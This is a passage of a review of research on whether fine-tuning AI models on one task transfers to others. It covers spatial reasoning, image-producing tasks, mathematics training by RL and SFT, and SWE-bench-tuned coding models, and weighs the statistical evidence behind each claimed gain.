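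The evidence for an effect of size is still limited. It comes from three models in one family, and harmful transfer showed no consistent trend with size and was worst in the middle-sized model. The Perfection Gap Factor may also exaggerate the effect, because it gives the same gain in points more weight when a model starts with a higher score, as larger models usually do.

All four runs per task also used the same test questions. BLINK has only 143 questions on spatial relations, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. A pattern that holds across many tasks is more reliable than a single cell of the matrix.

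One pattern did recur in another model, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion weights. The three tasks were judging visual similarity, recognising art styles and completing a scene like a jigsaw, and training on one helped with the others. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest this is because all three require comparing pictures. But all three also require choosing a picture from a few candidates, so the model may have learned to handle several pictures in one question. A control task that had the same layout but didn't need careful comparison would help to separate these explanations.

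They also tested the two smaller models on questions about videos of indoor scenes. Training on surface darkness helped here too, while training to tell real pictures from computer-made ones hurt performance. Counting objects was one of the video tasks that improved.

### Learning to see by producing images

Practising an answer format is less of a problem when the source task has no written answers. In *OmniTaskonomy*, Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained copies of BAGEL, a model that can produce both pictures and text, on 19 tasks whose answer is a picture. These included turning a photograph into a map of distances, filling in a missing region and putting shuffled pieces back in place. They then gave each copy the same general training in answering questions about pictures and compared its answers with those of a baseline that had received only the question training.

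They sorted 9,444 questions from seven existing benchmarks by the main ability each requires. Of the 19 abilities with more than 100 questions, five improved significantly after training on at least one of the picture-producing tasks. Counting and judging distances in three dimensions each improved after 12 of the 19 tasks, and putting parts of a picture in order improved after 11. Reading text and judging appearance did not improve significantly after any of the tasks.

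A shared skill could explain several of the gains. Training to locate objects raised the counting score by 2.5 points, and training to point at them raised it by 2.0. Producing distance maps raised the score on three-dimensional relations by 3.6 or 3.8 points, depending on the kind of map. Reassembling shuffled pictures raised the ordering score by 6.8 points, but filling in missing regions, which involves no shuffled pieces, raised it by 7.2. Ge and colleagues suggest that filling in a region teaches the model about the overall layout of a scene. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and one could find a similar explanation for almost any pair of visual tasks.

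Some of the gains could also be due to chance. With 361 combinations of source and ability, about 18 would reach significance at the 5% level by chance, and about half of those would be gains. The 35 gains in counting, three-dimensional relations and ordering are far too many to explain this way. However, all 19 results for each ability are compared with the same baseline, so if it happened to score low on counting, most sources would appear to improve counting. Ge and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

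The baseline also had less training in total. A comparison with a model trained for the same time on an unrelated task that produces images would show how much of the gain comes from additional training on images. This control would be especially useful because so many different sources improved counting.

A smaller experiment by the same group avoids part of the problem by using one puzzle in two forms. The model received a picture in shuffled pieces and either produced the restored picture or wrote down the correct order. A second puzzle used shuffled views of a picture at different zoom levels. On the zoom puzzle, training on 100,000 examples with picture answers plus 1,000 with written answers gave about the same result as training on 10,000 with written answers alone, so the picture training made the written task easier to learn. This worked best when the picture training came first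 and could change the weights that both tasks use. Mixing the two from the start gave weaker or less stable gains, unlike the mixed training of the 12 earlier tasks.

Ge and colleagues also asked whether they could have predicted which pairs of tasks would show gains. Before any training, they calculated the direction in which each task would push a set of the model's weights. Pairs with more similar directions tended to show larger gains, with a correlation of 0.53 across 133 pairs.

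### Spatial reasoning: narrow or broad gains

Models have trouble with questions about where things are and how they would look after a change, so several groups have built large training sets for spatial reasoning. The groups disagree about how widely the training helps.

In *Spatial-DISE*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) sort spatial questions into four types, based on whether a question concerns the parts of one object or the relations between several, and whether the arrangement is fixed or changes, such as by rotation. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on one type at a time, its score rose mainly on that type, and its scores on the others changed little or fell. They conclude that the types are largely separate skills.

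The results don't justify so strong a conclusion. On three of the four types, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points on either side of a score, so a reported transfer of 3.9 points could be due to chance. The starting model scored between 16% and 32% on the four types, and guessing gives about 25%, so it had little ability to lose. A lower score may only mean that it started picking different wrong answers.

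Training on the whole set raised the model's score on the group's own test from 26.1% to 47.0%, and its scores on all five outside benchmarks by 1.5 to 12.2 points. The largest outside gain was on OmniSpatial, where the model started at 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A second model, SpaceOm, started at 27.9% on OmniSpatial and gained about half as much. The first model's larger gain may therefore come partly from learning to answer in the expected form.

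*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reason about scenes they haven't seen. The model gets several views of a room, reads that someone has moved an object or turned the whole layout, and has to work out the new relations. People scored 87.2%, and the best of 21 models scored 58.0%. Six existing models trained specifically for spatial reasoning scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, while guessing would score 25.9%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that existing spatial training doesn't transfer to predicting changes, but they don't give the six models' scores before that training, so we can't tell what it added. Huang and colleagues compared one of the six, SpaceR, with its starting model on their own test. SpaceR scored 27.0%, and the starting model scored 26.1%.

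Li and colleagues then used their method to generate questions about other rooms and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on those questions. Its score on their test almost doubled, from 34.0% to 65.7%, and its average on six outside benchmarks rose from 33.5% to 38.1%.

In *GRAID*, Elmaaroufi, Lai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a model with 11 billion weights, on questions they generated from road photographs in which the position of every object was already known. Their results look the broadest. The last column of this table averages the gains on benchmarks that other groups built.

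| Training data | Gain on the group's own test, in points | Average gain on outside benchmarks, in points | Smallest and largest outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial-DISE | +20.9 | +4.9 | +1.5 and +12.2 |
| SpaceCast-Bench | +31.7 | +4.6 | −0.3 and +10.2 |
| GRAID | +49.7 | +15.8 | 0.0 and +26.3 |

(The GRAID model tested on outside benchmarks came from a separate training run.)

#### What the GRAID model learned

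In one experiment, Elmaaroufi and colleagues trained the model on six types of question, such as whether one object is to the left of another and how many objects there are. They then tested it on these and 13 other types, using road photographs from the training collection and from a second one. Overall scores rose by 47.5 points on the first collection and 38.0 on the second, and scores on most of the untrained types improved. Scores fell on a few counting questions, which the researchers suspect is due to overfitting.

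Some of the gains are suspiciously large. The score for judging whether the leftmost object is wider than it is tall rose by 90 points on one collection and 92 on the other. The starting model therefore scored at most 10% on the first and 8% on the second, although guessing yes or no should give about 50%. Its answers were presumably missing or unreadable, and fine-tuning may simply have taught it to give short answers. A model that usually answers "yes" might also do well, because most vehicles are wider than they are tall when seen from the side.

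The results on BLINK suggest the same conclusion. This table compares scores on ten BLINK tasks with the score expected from guessing, calculated from the number of answer options.

| BLINK task | Guessing (%) | Before training (%) | After training on GRAID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which point is closer | 50 | 10.5 | 51.6 |
| Which surface is darker | 33 | 0.8 | 29.1 |
| Functional correspondence | 25 | 3.1 | 21.5 |
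| Visual correspondence | 25 | 5.2 | 37.2 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 12.2 | 37.4 |
| Spatial relations | 50 | 36.4 | 67.1 |
| Counting | 25 | 25.0 | 45.8 |
| Art style | 50 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| Visual similarity | 50 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Object localisation | 50 | 61.5 | 60.7 |

The largest gain, 41 points on judging which point is closer, brought the model to about the level of guessing. The model still scored below guessing on surface darkness and functional correspondence after training. Training made almost no difference on tasks where the starting model already scored near or above guessing, except for counting. The trained model scored well above guessing on counting and spatial relations, and the training data contains a great many questions of both kinds.

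Visual and semantic correspondence are the best candidates for broader transfer, since the model scored about 12 points above guessing on each after training, and GRAID has no questions about matching points between two pictures. But the model may already have had this ability before training and failed to state its answers clearly.

Other outside benchmarks fit the same explanation. The score rose by 20.8 points on A-OKVQA, which is strange because its questions need general knowledge and the model was trained on road photographs. (Elmaaroufi and colleagues report this as 32.5%, the relative gain.) On NaturalBench, where the starting model already scored 73.7%, the score didn't change. So the GRAID results are good evidence that the model learned to count and compare positions in new photographs, but much weaker evidence that its spatial reasoning improved in general.

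#### Whether likeness to the training data explains the gains

All three models gained far more on questions that the same group had generated than on outside benchmarks, so similarity between the training and test questions clearly matters. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 works on spatial training data. Only ten used a main test independent of their own method of generating training data. In the others, part of the improvement could come from wording, pictures or rules for producing answers that the training data and the test shared.

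Among outside benchmarks, though, similarity to the training task does not reliably predict the size of the gain. One of Li and colleagues' six targets, MindCube, tests whether a model can work out from a few views of a scene what would happen if an object moved. Their model had been trained on a similar task, yet its score fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 31.2% to 30.8%. Its score rose by 6.0 points on SPARTQA, which describes its scenes only in words.

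Li and colleagues also trained the model by RL on questions from the same generator. It gained only 3.7 points on their own test, while SFT gained 31.7. Its average gain on the six outside benchmarks was 4.2 points, nearly as large as with SFT, although it gained 14.0 on MindCube and lost 2.4 on SPARTQA. The outside benchmarks were equally similar to the training questions for RL and SFT, so similarity can't explain the difference between them. A model that gains as much on outside benchmarks as on its own test may have learned to use abilities it already had, but these results can't confirm that.

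Mallahnezhad and colleagues likewise conclude that task similarity shouldn't be the only explanation for transfer. The starting model's trouble with the answer format probably explains much of the apparent difference between GRAID and the other two training sets. It would be fairer to first teach the model to answer multiple-choice questions on an unrelated subject, then train a separate copy of it on each of the three sets.

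Testers can also remove the answer options. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) has 1,400 questions about cluttered real scenes, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. The top model score was 54.9% on the multiple-choice version and 40.9% on the open-ended one. People also found the open-ended version harder, scoring 64.9% instead of 87.6%. Training that improves spatial reasoning should raise a model's score on both versions, while practice at choosing among options should help mainly on the multiple-choice version.

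## Mathematics and puzzles as training for other reasoning

Developers train many models on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and they often hope this training will improve reasoning in general. Huan and colleagues tested whether it does by surveying released models and training three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base.

### Released models

The survey gives a Transferability Index for 15 trained models. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following precise instructions or answering questions about a passage, the index is negative for all nine models trained by SFT and positive for five of the six trained by RL. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, such as science and programming, it is positive for eight of the nine SFT models and all six RL models. So SFT and RL differ mainly in how much they damage skills far from mathematics.

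The survey can't show that the training method caused this difference, because the two groups also had different starting models. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models that already followed instructions well, while all six RL models started from base models, which had only been pre-trained. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0% to 47.7% after SFT, and SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4% to 48.4% after RL. They ended with almost the same score, but OpenThinker2-7B had started with much more instruction-following ability to lose.

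### One starting model, three kinds of training

The three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base allow a fairer comparison because all were trained on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions for the two SFT copies, with thinking for one and without it for the other, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer.

The RL copy received no solutions. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compared the reward for each attempt with the rewards for the other attempts at the same problem:

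advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

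The scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Starting model | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| *Other reasoning (average of four)* | *30.2* | *45.3* | *44.1* | *51.0* |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
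| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 as the RL copy's average on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

The copy trained with RL did at least as well as the starting model on every benchmark. The copy trained with SFT with thinking improved nearly as much as the RL copy on contest mathematics, but both SFT copies did worse than the starting model on all four tasks that need little reasoning.

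Some of these losses may come from how the model answers. Huan and colleagues also tested the finished Qwen3-14B, which its developers had trained to answer either with or without thinking. With thinking off, it scored 70.7% on HaluEval, 90.5% on IFEval and 44.1% on CoQA. With thinking on, it scored 5.5%, 42.9% and 2.6%, almost the same as the copy trained by SFT with thinking. Short answers evidently do better on these tests. But the copy trained without thinking also did badly on HaluEval and IFEval, so long reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

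The change of style can also be a fault. In one example, the model had to repeat the request word for word and then write a resignation email. The RL copy did both. The SFT copy began by reasoning aloud about the instructions and went on repeating itself for more than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

### How far training moved the model

To explain the difference, Huan and colleagues measured how much each kind of training had changed the model internally. They gave the same questions to the model before and after training and recorded its hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Principal component analysis reduced these numbers to two coordinates that keep as much of the variation as possible. Averaging the coordinates over all layers gives one point z for each model, and the shift is the distance between the two points:

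shift = ‖z after training − z before training‖

On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 for RL, 19.2 for SFT with thinking and 21.4 for SFT without thinking. Huan and colleagues conclude that RL preserves the internal structure that other skills depend on.

However, the shifts don't match the losses well. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the shift was 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT with thinking, but the RL model scored 53.2% on average and the SFT model scored 21.1%. SFT without thinking shifted the model three times as far, yet that model scored 29.0%, higher than the one trained with thinking. The released models show the same mismatch. OpenThinker2-7B and S1.1-7B started from the same model, and OpenThinker2-7B shifted about 27 times as far on these tasks, but it lost 31 points on average compared with 25 for S1.1-7B.

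Changes in the probabilities of words fit the scores better. Suppose that two models assign probabilities P and Q to each possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P × log(P ÷ Q)

and it is zero if the models agree on every token. Between the starting model and the RL copy, the divergence was 0.084 on MATH500 and only 0.019 on IFEval. For SFT without thinking, it was 0.372 and 0.283. Huan and colleagues also checked how highly the starting model would have ranked each token that a trained copy wrote. The average change in rank was 0.98 places for RL and 10.6 for SFT without thinking.

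Small changes to a model's next-word probabilities can explain why it keeps its other skills. If training hardly alters those probabilities in an email, the model will write almost the same email as before. But small changes are not evidence of transfer, because a model that training left unchanged would have zero divergence everywhere and would keep every skill without gaining any. The RL copy's IFEval score went from 69.2% to 70.0%, as expected from a small change. Its 15-point gain on graduate-level science must come from some change in how it answers science questions, but we can't tell from these measurements whether it reasons better or writes more readable answers.

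### Repeating the experiment

A base model has had no training in following instructions, so some of its gains may come from learning the answer format, as its starting score of 10.7% on ACPBench suggested. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same starting model and nearly the same problems but their own testing procedure, and measured a starting score of 54.3% on ACPBench.

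This table compares the gains in points. "SFT" here means SFT with thinking.

| Benchmark | RL, original | RL, repeat | SFT, original | SFT, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | +15.1 | +4.9 | +13.3 | +13.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +10.9 | +5.9 | −7.8 | −10.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +54.7 | +11.8 | +57.9 | +7.5 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | +2.6 | +0.9 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
| CoQA | +18.2 | +41.8 | −8.3 | −10.2 |
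| MC-TACO | +6.3 | +13.5 | −29.5 | +16.7 |
| IFEval | +0.8 | −6.6 | −26.9 | −44.2 |
| HaluEval | +5.0 | −6.7 | −33.4 | −35.8 |

Most of the large gain in planning disappeared. After RL, the gains on all four benchmarks of other reasoning shrank but stayed positive, and the small gains on IFEval and HaluEval became losses. The RL copy also learned less mathematics this time, reaching 33.1% on AIME 2024 instead of 55.7%, so it had less to transfer. SFT again did far more harm than RL on IFEval and HaluEval.

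Cheng and colleagues then gave the same mathematics training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. RL raised its scores on only 4 of 14 tasks outside mathematics and lowered them on 10, compared with 8 and 6 for Qwen. This was not a strong test of transfer, because Gemma gained only 2 points on MATH500 and many of its losses were small, such as the drop from 69.3% to 68.1% on IFEval. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that mathematics training will improve an instruction-trained model in general.

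SFT lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 tasks. Both models also scored 0.0% on HaluEval after SFT, presumably because their answers were missing or unreadable, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models still knew. Format affects mathematics scores too. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one model scored 13% on 500 MATH problems before it was trained to find counterexamples, largely because it didn't follow the answer template.

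*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested five narrower skills: calculating, listing all cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. RL kept these skills more balanced than SFT, which often improved calculation or error-finding but lowered simulation and listing below the starting model's level. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model transferred only weakly to tasks that need little reasoning. The error-finding score requires an explicit self-check as well as a right answer, which may favour models that have copied a teacher's habit of writing "wait". The study shares an author and much of its set-up with Huan and colleagues' experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

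RL seems to do less damage than SFT on another model's solutions, since both Qwen and Gemma showed this difference. The evidence that mathematics training improves other reasoning is weaker, because the gains depended much more on the starting model and testing procedure.

### The training method or the source of the answers

The experiments so far changed both the training method and the source of the answers. In RL, the model learned from its own answers, which is called on-policy training, while in SFT it learned from another model's. In the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Huan and colleagues identify on-policy training as the main cause of transfer, whether the model learns by RL or SFT.

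RL and SFT also differed in the amount of training data. RL produced more than a million attempts over 140 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. SFT used about one accepted solution per problem.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the source and amount of the solutions used for SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%, while SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower. SFT on solutions from the RL-trained model gave better results outside mathematics than SFT on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B did better still.

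They then increased the number of solutions to match RL, which had made eight attempts at each problem. With about 39,000 correct solutions, SFT came close to RL on other reasoning. SFT matched RL when they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of these contained correct steps. When 90% of the training data came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL.

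So SFT can produce as much transfer as RL. But most of the best training data came from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that SFT could have done this without RL. Format may also have affected the averages. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test where guessing among ten options gives about 10%.

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They tested whether training carries over to the same task with changed rules, which is a smaller step than from mathematics to medicine. In one game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. It trains with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and is then tested with other values for them. SFT models did well under the old rule but often failed under the new one.

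Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced this failure and looked for its cause. They also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them to use numbers for the same moves. After enough SFT, success fell almost to zero. The researchers then kept the new instructions but accepted moves written in the old words. Success returned to about its former level, which showed that the models could still solve the puzzle but were answering with the old words instead of the numbers.

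Every training prompt had used the same four words for the moves, so the models could solve the training puzzles without using that part of the instructions. When Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each training example, SFT models followed new names well. For harder puzzles, with larger grids or more boxes, the models also needed worked reasoning in the training examples. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these games. Here too, the worked reasoning came from a model trained with RL on the same tasks. But the failure to follow new names was clearly due to the training data, and varying the prompts was enough to correct it.

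On-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model guides it token by token, raises a different problem for testing transfer. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students generally improved at mathematics even when they practised only on code or science questions. The subject mattered less than the teacher. The gain in mathematics may therefore have come from the teacher's knowledge, so it isn't evidence that practising code or science teaches mathematics.

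### Which fields help which

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four fields by training Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The other puzzles came in 36 types. The table gives the gains in points.

| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
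|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any field raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points. Logic and puzzle scores gained little from training on other fields, although training on logic itself brought the model to 97.7% on the logic test. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a great deal of mathematics in pre-training but little logic or puzzle material, so RL in any field could bring out its mathematical ability, while logic and puzzles needed their own training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that mathematics, code and science gained from training on other fields, while logic, simulation and questions about tables gained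 little.

All four kinds of training probably taught the model to use what it already knew and to state its answer properly, since puzzles about liars seem unlikely to teach nearly as much mathematics as mathematics problems do. The science scores are consistent with this explanation. The model started between 8% and 11% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6%, which is still below guessing, so that gain is no evidence of better scientific reasoning.

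Yang and colleagues also trained models on one field and then another, and found that the second round of RL can damage a skill learned in the first, which the table doesn't show. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but after further training on mathematics it scored 25.4%, about the level of guessing. A model trained in the opposite order ended at 40.8%. Mixing mathematics, science and logic from the start avoided most of the damage, with scores of 80.4% on mathematics, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic.

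Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested transfer among mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each field by RL, then transferred what it had learned to a student with very few trainable numbers. For each student and each other field, they report a score that the student's true average should exceed with 95% probability. With m test problems and n answers to each, it is

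lower bound = measured score − (1 + √(1 ÷ n)) × √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2m))

For their 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, the formula subtracts about 2.4 points.

Training on mathematics carried over to other fields the most. After it, the lower bound was above the starting model's score in all three other fields, by 25.9 points in general knowledge. But training on the other fields improved mathematics little. After training on database queries, the bound on mathematics was 4.0 points below the starting model's score, although the formula for the bound subtracts 2.4 of those points.

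Mathematics training probably raised the general-knowledge score by helping the model use knowledge it already had. It is unlikely to have taught new knowledge, because the test includes questions on law and medicine, and Zhu and colleagues compressed everything the student had learned from mathematics into less than a kilobyte. The training may also have taught the answer format, since the general-knowledge test accepts only boxed answers, which the mathematics training rewards. But format can't explain the whole pattern, because general-knowledge training also rewards boxed answers and did little to improve mathematics scores.

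Both experiments found that transfer between two fields can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Mathematics gained from training on each of the other fields in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but it was the hardest field to improve in Zhu and colleagues'. The experiments used different starting models, mathematics tests and other fields. Yang and colleagues used MATH500, a well-known benchmark. Earlier experiments found that a related Qwen model could recite many of its problems and improve on them even when trained with random rewards. Zhu and colleagues used a much larger collection with problems up to olympiad level. Training the same starting model and testing it on both collections would show how much of the difference in results comes from MATH500.

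Whole fields may also be too broad a unit for studying transfer. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) varied the topic of mathematics problems separately from the approach needed to solve them. In all 40 comparisons, across five starting models, training on a different topic with the same approach improved performance on the target problems more than training on the same topic with a different approach. The problems were synthetic, and we can't tell from final answers how the models reached them. Still, this is better evidence of a shared skill than most gains between fields, because the same-topic problems were closer to the targets in wording, which would have favoured the opposite result.

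## Coding and agent benchmarks

Developers also train many models to fix bugs in real software, where running tests shows whether a fix works. They usually measure the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the text of the report, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. According to *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, an article from the programming-tool company JetBrains, professional developers checked that the reports are clear and the tests suitable.

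SWE-bench tests a narrow task, though people often read its score as a measure of general coding ability. *BeyondSWE* (2026) puts the average fix at about 12 lines of code in one or two files. Developers also answer questions about a codebase, write tests and reorganise code without changing what it does, which are the three kinds of work in *SWE Atlas* (2026). *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) adds building a whole library from scratch, and cites a 2019 study in which developers spent 15% of their time actively coding. The claim that training on SWE-bench improves coding could therefore refer to many different tasks.

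### Other tasks in the same code

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, chose targets close to the benchmark. They built three tasks from Django, a Python framework for websites, because 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from it. If training on SWE-bench makes a model better at working in real codebases, the improvement should appear in this one first. The tasks all concern methods, the functions that belong to a class:

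- **Generation.** The model writes a missing method from its declaration, a description and the rest of the file.
- **Completion.** The model sees the file up to about the middle of a method and writes the rest of that method.
- **Repair.** The model sees a file with one broken method and the error messages from the failed tests. It has to find the method and rewrite it.

Each task has 359 test items, and an answer is correct if it passes Django's own tests. To test transfer to a less similar task, the researchers added 341 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems that don't involve an existing codebase.

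They then tested seven released checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that other developers had tuned for SWE-bench. The table shows each checkpoint's change in points from its starting model. The first four started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the next two from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the last from Qwen3-32B.

| Checkpoint | SWE-bench | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
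| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench. On other tasks, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10, and Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the gains don't transfer.

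The results that make up the total differed by task. Generation improved for six of the seven checkpoints, while completion and repair each got worse for six. The losses on repair are surprising, because repair looks most like the checkpoints' training tasks. Only DeepSWE-Preview improved on all three Django tasks. Its developers trained it with RL, which would fit the finding from mathematics that RL does less damage than SFT. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one checkpoint whose starting model differed from the others'.

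### Which changes could be chance

Each model answered each item only once. If we treat the two scores in a comparison as independent, a change on a Django task must exceed about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level. None of the ten rises is that large. Seven of the falls clearly exceed the threshold, six of them from OpenHands LM and SWE-agent-LM-7B, and an eighth is borderline.

Comparing the models item by item gives a narrower margin of error, and the published counts allow this for SWE-agent-LM-32B on generation. The starting model got 230 items right and the tuned model got 239, with 213 in common. The tuned model therefore lost 17 items and gained 26. This is a rise of 2.5 points with a margin of error of 3.6 points either way, so chance could easily explain it.

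A single margin of 3.6 points is a rough standard for the whole table, because the margin is wider for a checkpoint that changed more of its answers. Eleven falls and two rises exceed 3.6 points. The rises are Skywork-SWE on generation and DeepSWE-Preview on repair. The other 15 changes could be noise.

Four of the six rises in generation rely on a single run of the same starting model, so they aren't independent, and the six together are less convincing than they look. The falls in repair aren't independent either, although most of them are larger than the rises.

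### Unreadable answers and lost skill

SWE-agent-LM-7B fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on generation mainly because of how it formatted its answers. In 113 cases where the starting model had been right, the testing program couldn't run the tuned model's output, often because the model had wrapped its code in tags. Another 54 answers had indentation errors. OpenHands LM also sometimes failed to follow the required format.

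These two checkpoints account for 87% of the net loss on the Django tasks. Without them, scores across all four targets fell in 11 cases and rose in 9, and scores on the Django tasks fell by an average of 1.6 points. The evidence that the training does not transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does general damage.

Shibaev and colleagues also classified the errors behind every answer that went from right to wrong. They attribute 47% to format and 53% to real mistakes. The real mistakes include syntax errors, which stray text around the code can also cause, so their true share may be lower than 53%. But Skywork-SWE, SWE-agent-LM-32B and R2EGym-32B-Agent mostly followed the format and still lost 5.6 to 7.2 points on repair, so they may have become worse at finding a bug from one file and an error message.

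A further experiment changes the picture. On SWE-bench, a model usually works through a scaffold, a program that lets it search files, run commands and edit code in several steps. The Django tasks normally required a single answer without tools. When the researchers put the generation task into the SWE-agent scaffold with a limit of ten steps, the results were:

| Model | Single answer (%) | Scaffold, ten steps (%) |
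|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (starting model) | 64.1 | 8.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (starting model) | 52.9 | 0.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 |

The larger starting model could write most of the methods but rarely did so through the scaffold. Training for SWE-bench raised its score with the scaffold by 31 points, even though it hadn't been tuned for this task. So skill at using the tools did carry over. Gaining that skill probably also explains part of the improvement on SWE-bench, where the two Qwen2.5-Coder models started at only 7.0% and 1.8%.

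With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, about what its starting model scores with a single answer. Shibaev and colleagues see this as further evidence that the training didn't improve coding itself. They didn't give the starting model 75 steps, so we don't know how much of the 31-point advantage would remain with that many steps.

### Training on one Django task at a time

The released checkpoints differ in training data and procedure, so the researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 32B on one Django task at a time. They trained on 3,180 Python methods and kept classes related by inheritance together, in either the training or the test data.

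All six models improved by 5.3 to 23.1 points on the task they were trained on. In the 18 comparisons on other tasks, 5 scores rose and 13 fell. The largest losses came from training the 7B model on completion, which lowered its generation score by 33.2 points and its repair score by 16.4. Completion requires only the rest of a method, while generation and repair require all of it. Shibaev and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model's habit of writing only the rest.

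Only one of the five rises exceeds 3.6 points. The 32B model gained 5.0 points on generation when trained on repair, but lost 4.5 points on repair when trained on generation. Repair practice may include most of what generation requires, since the model writes a whole method in both, while generation gives no practice in finding a bug. The researchers used a standard training recipe without trying to optimise it. Training one model on all three tasks together would have shown whether the losses are avoidable.

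### From small open models to the strongest ones

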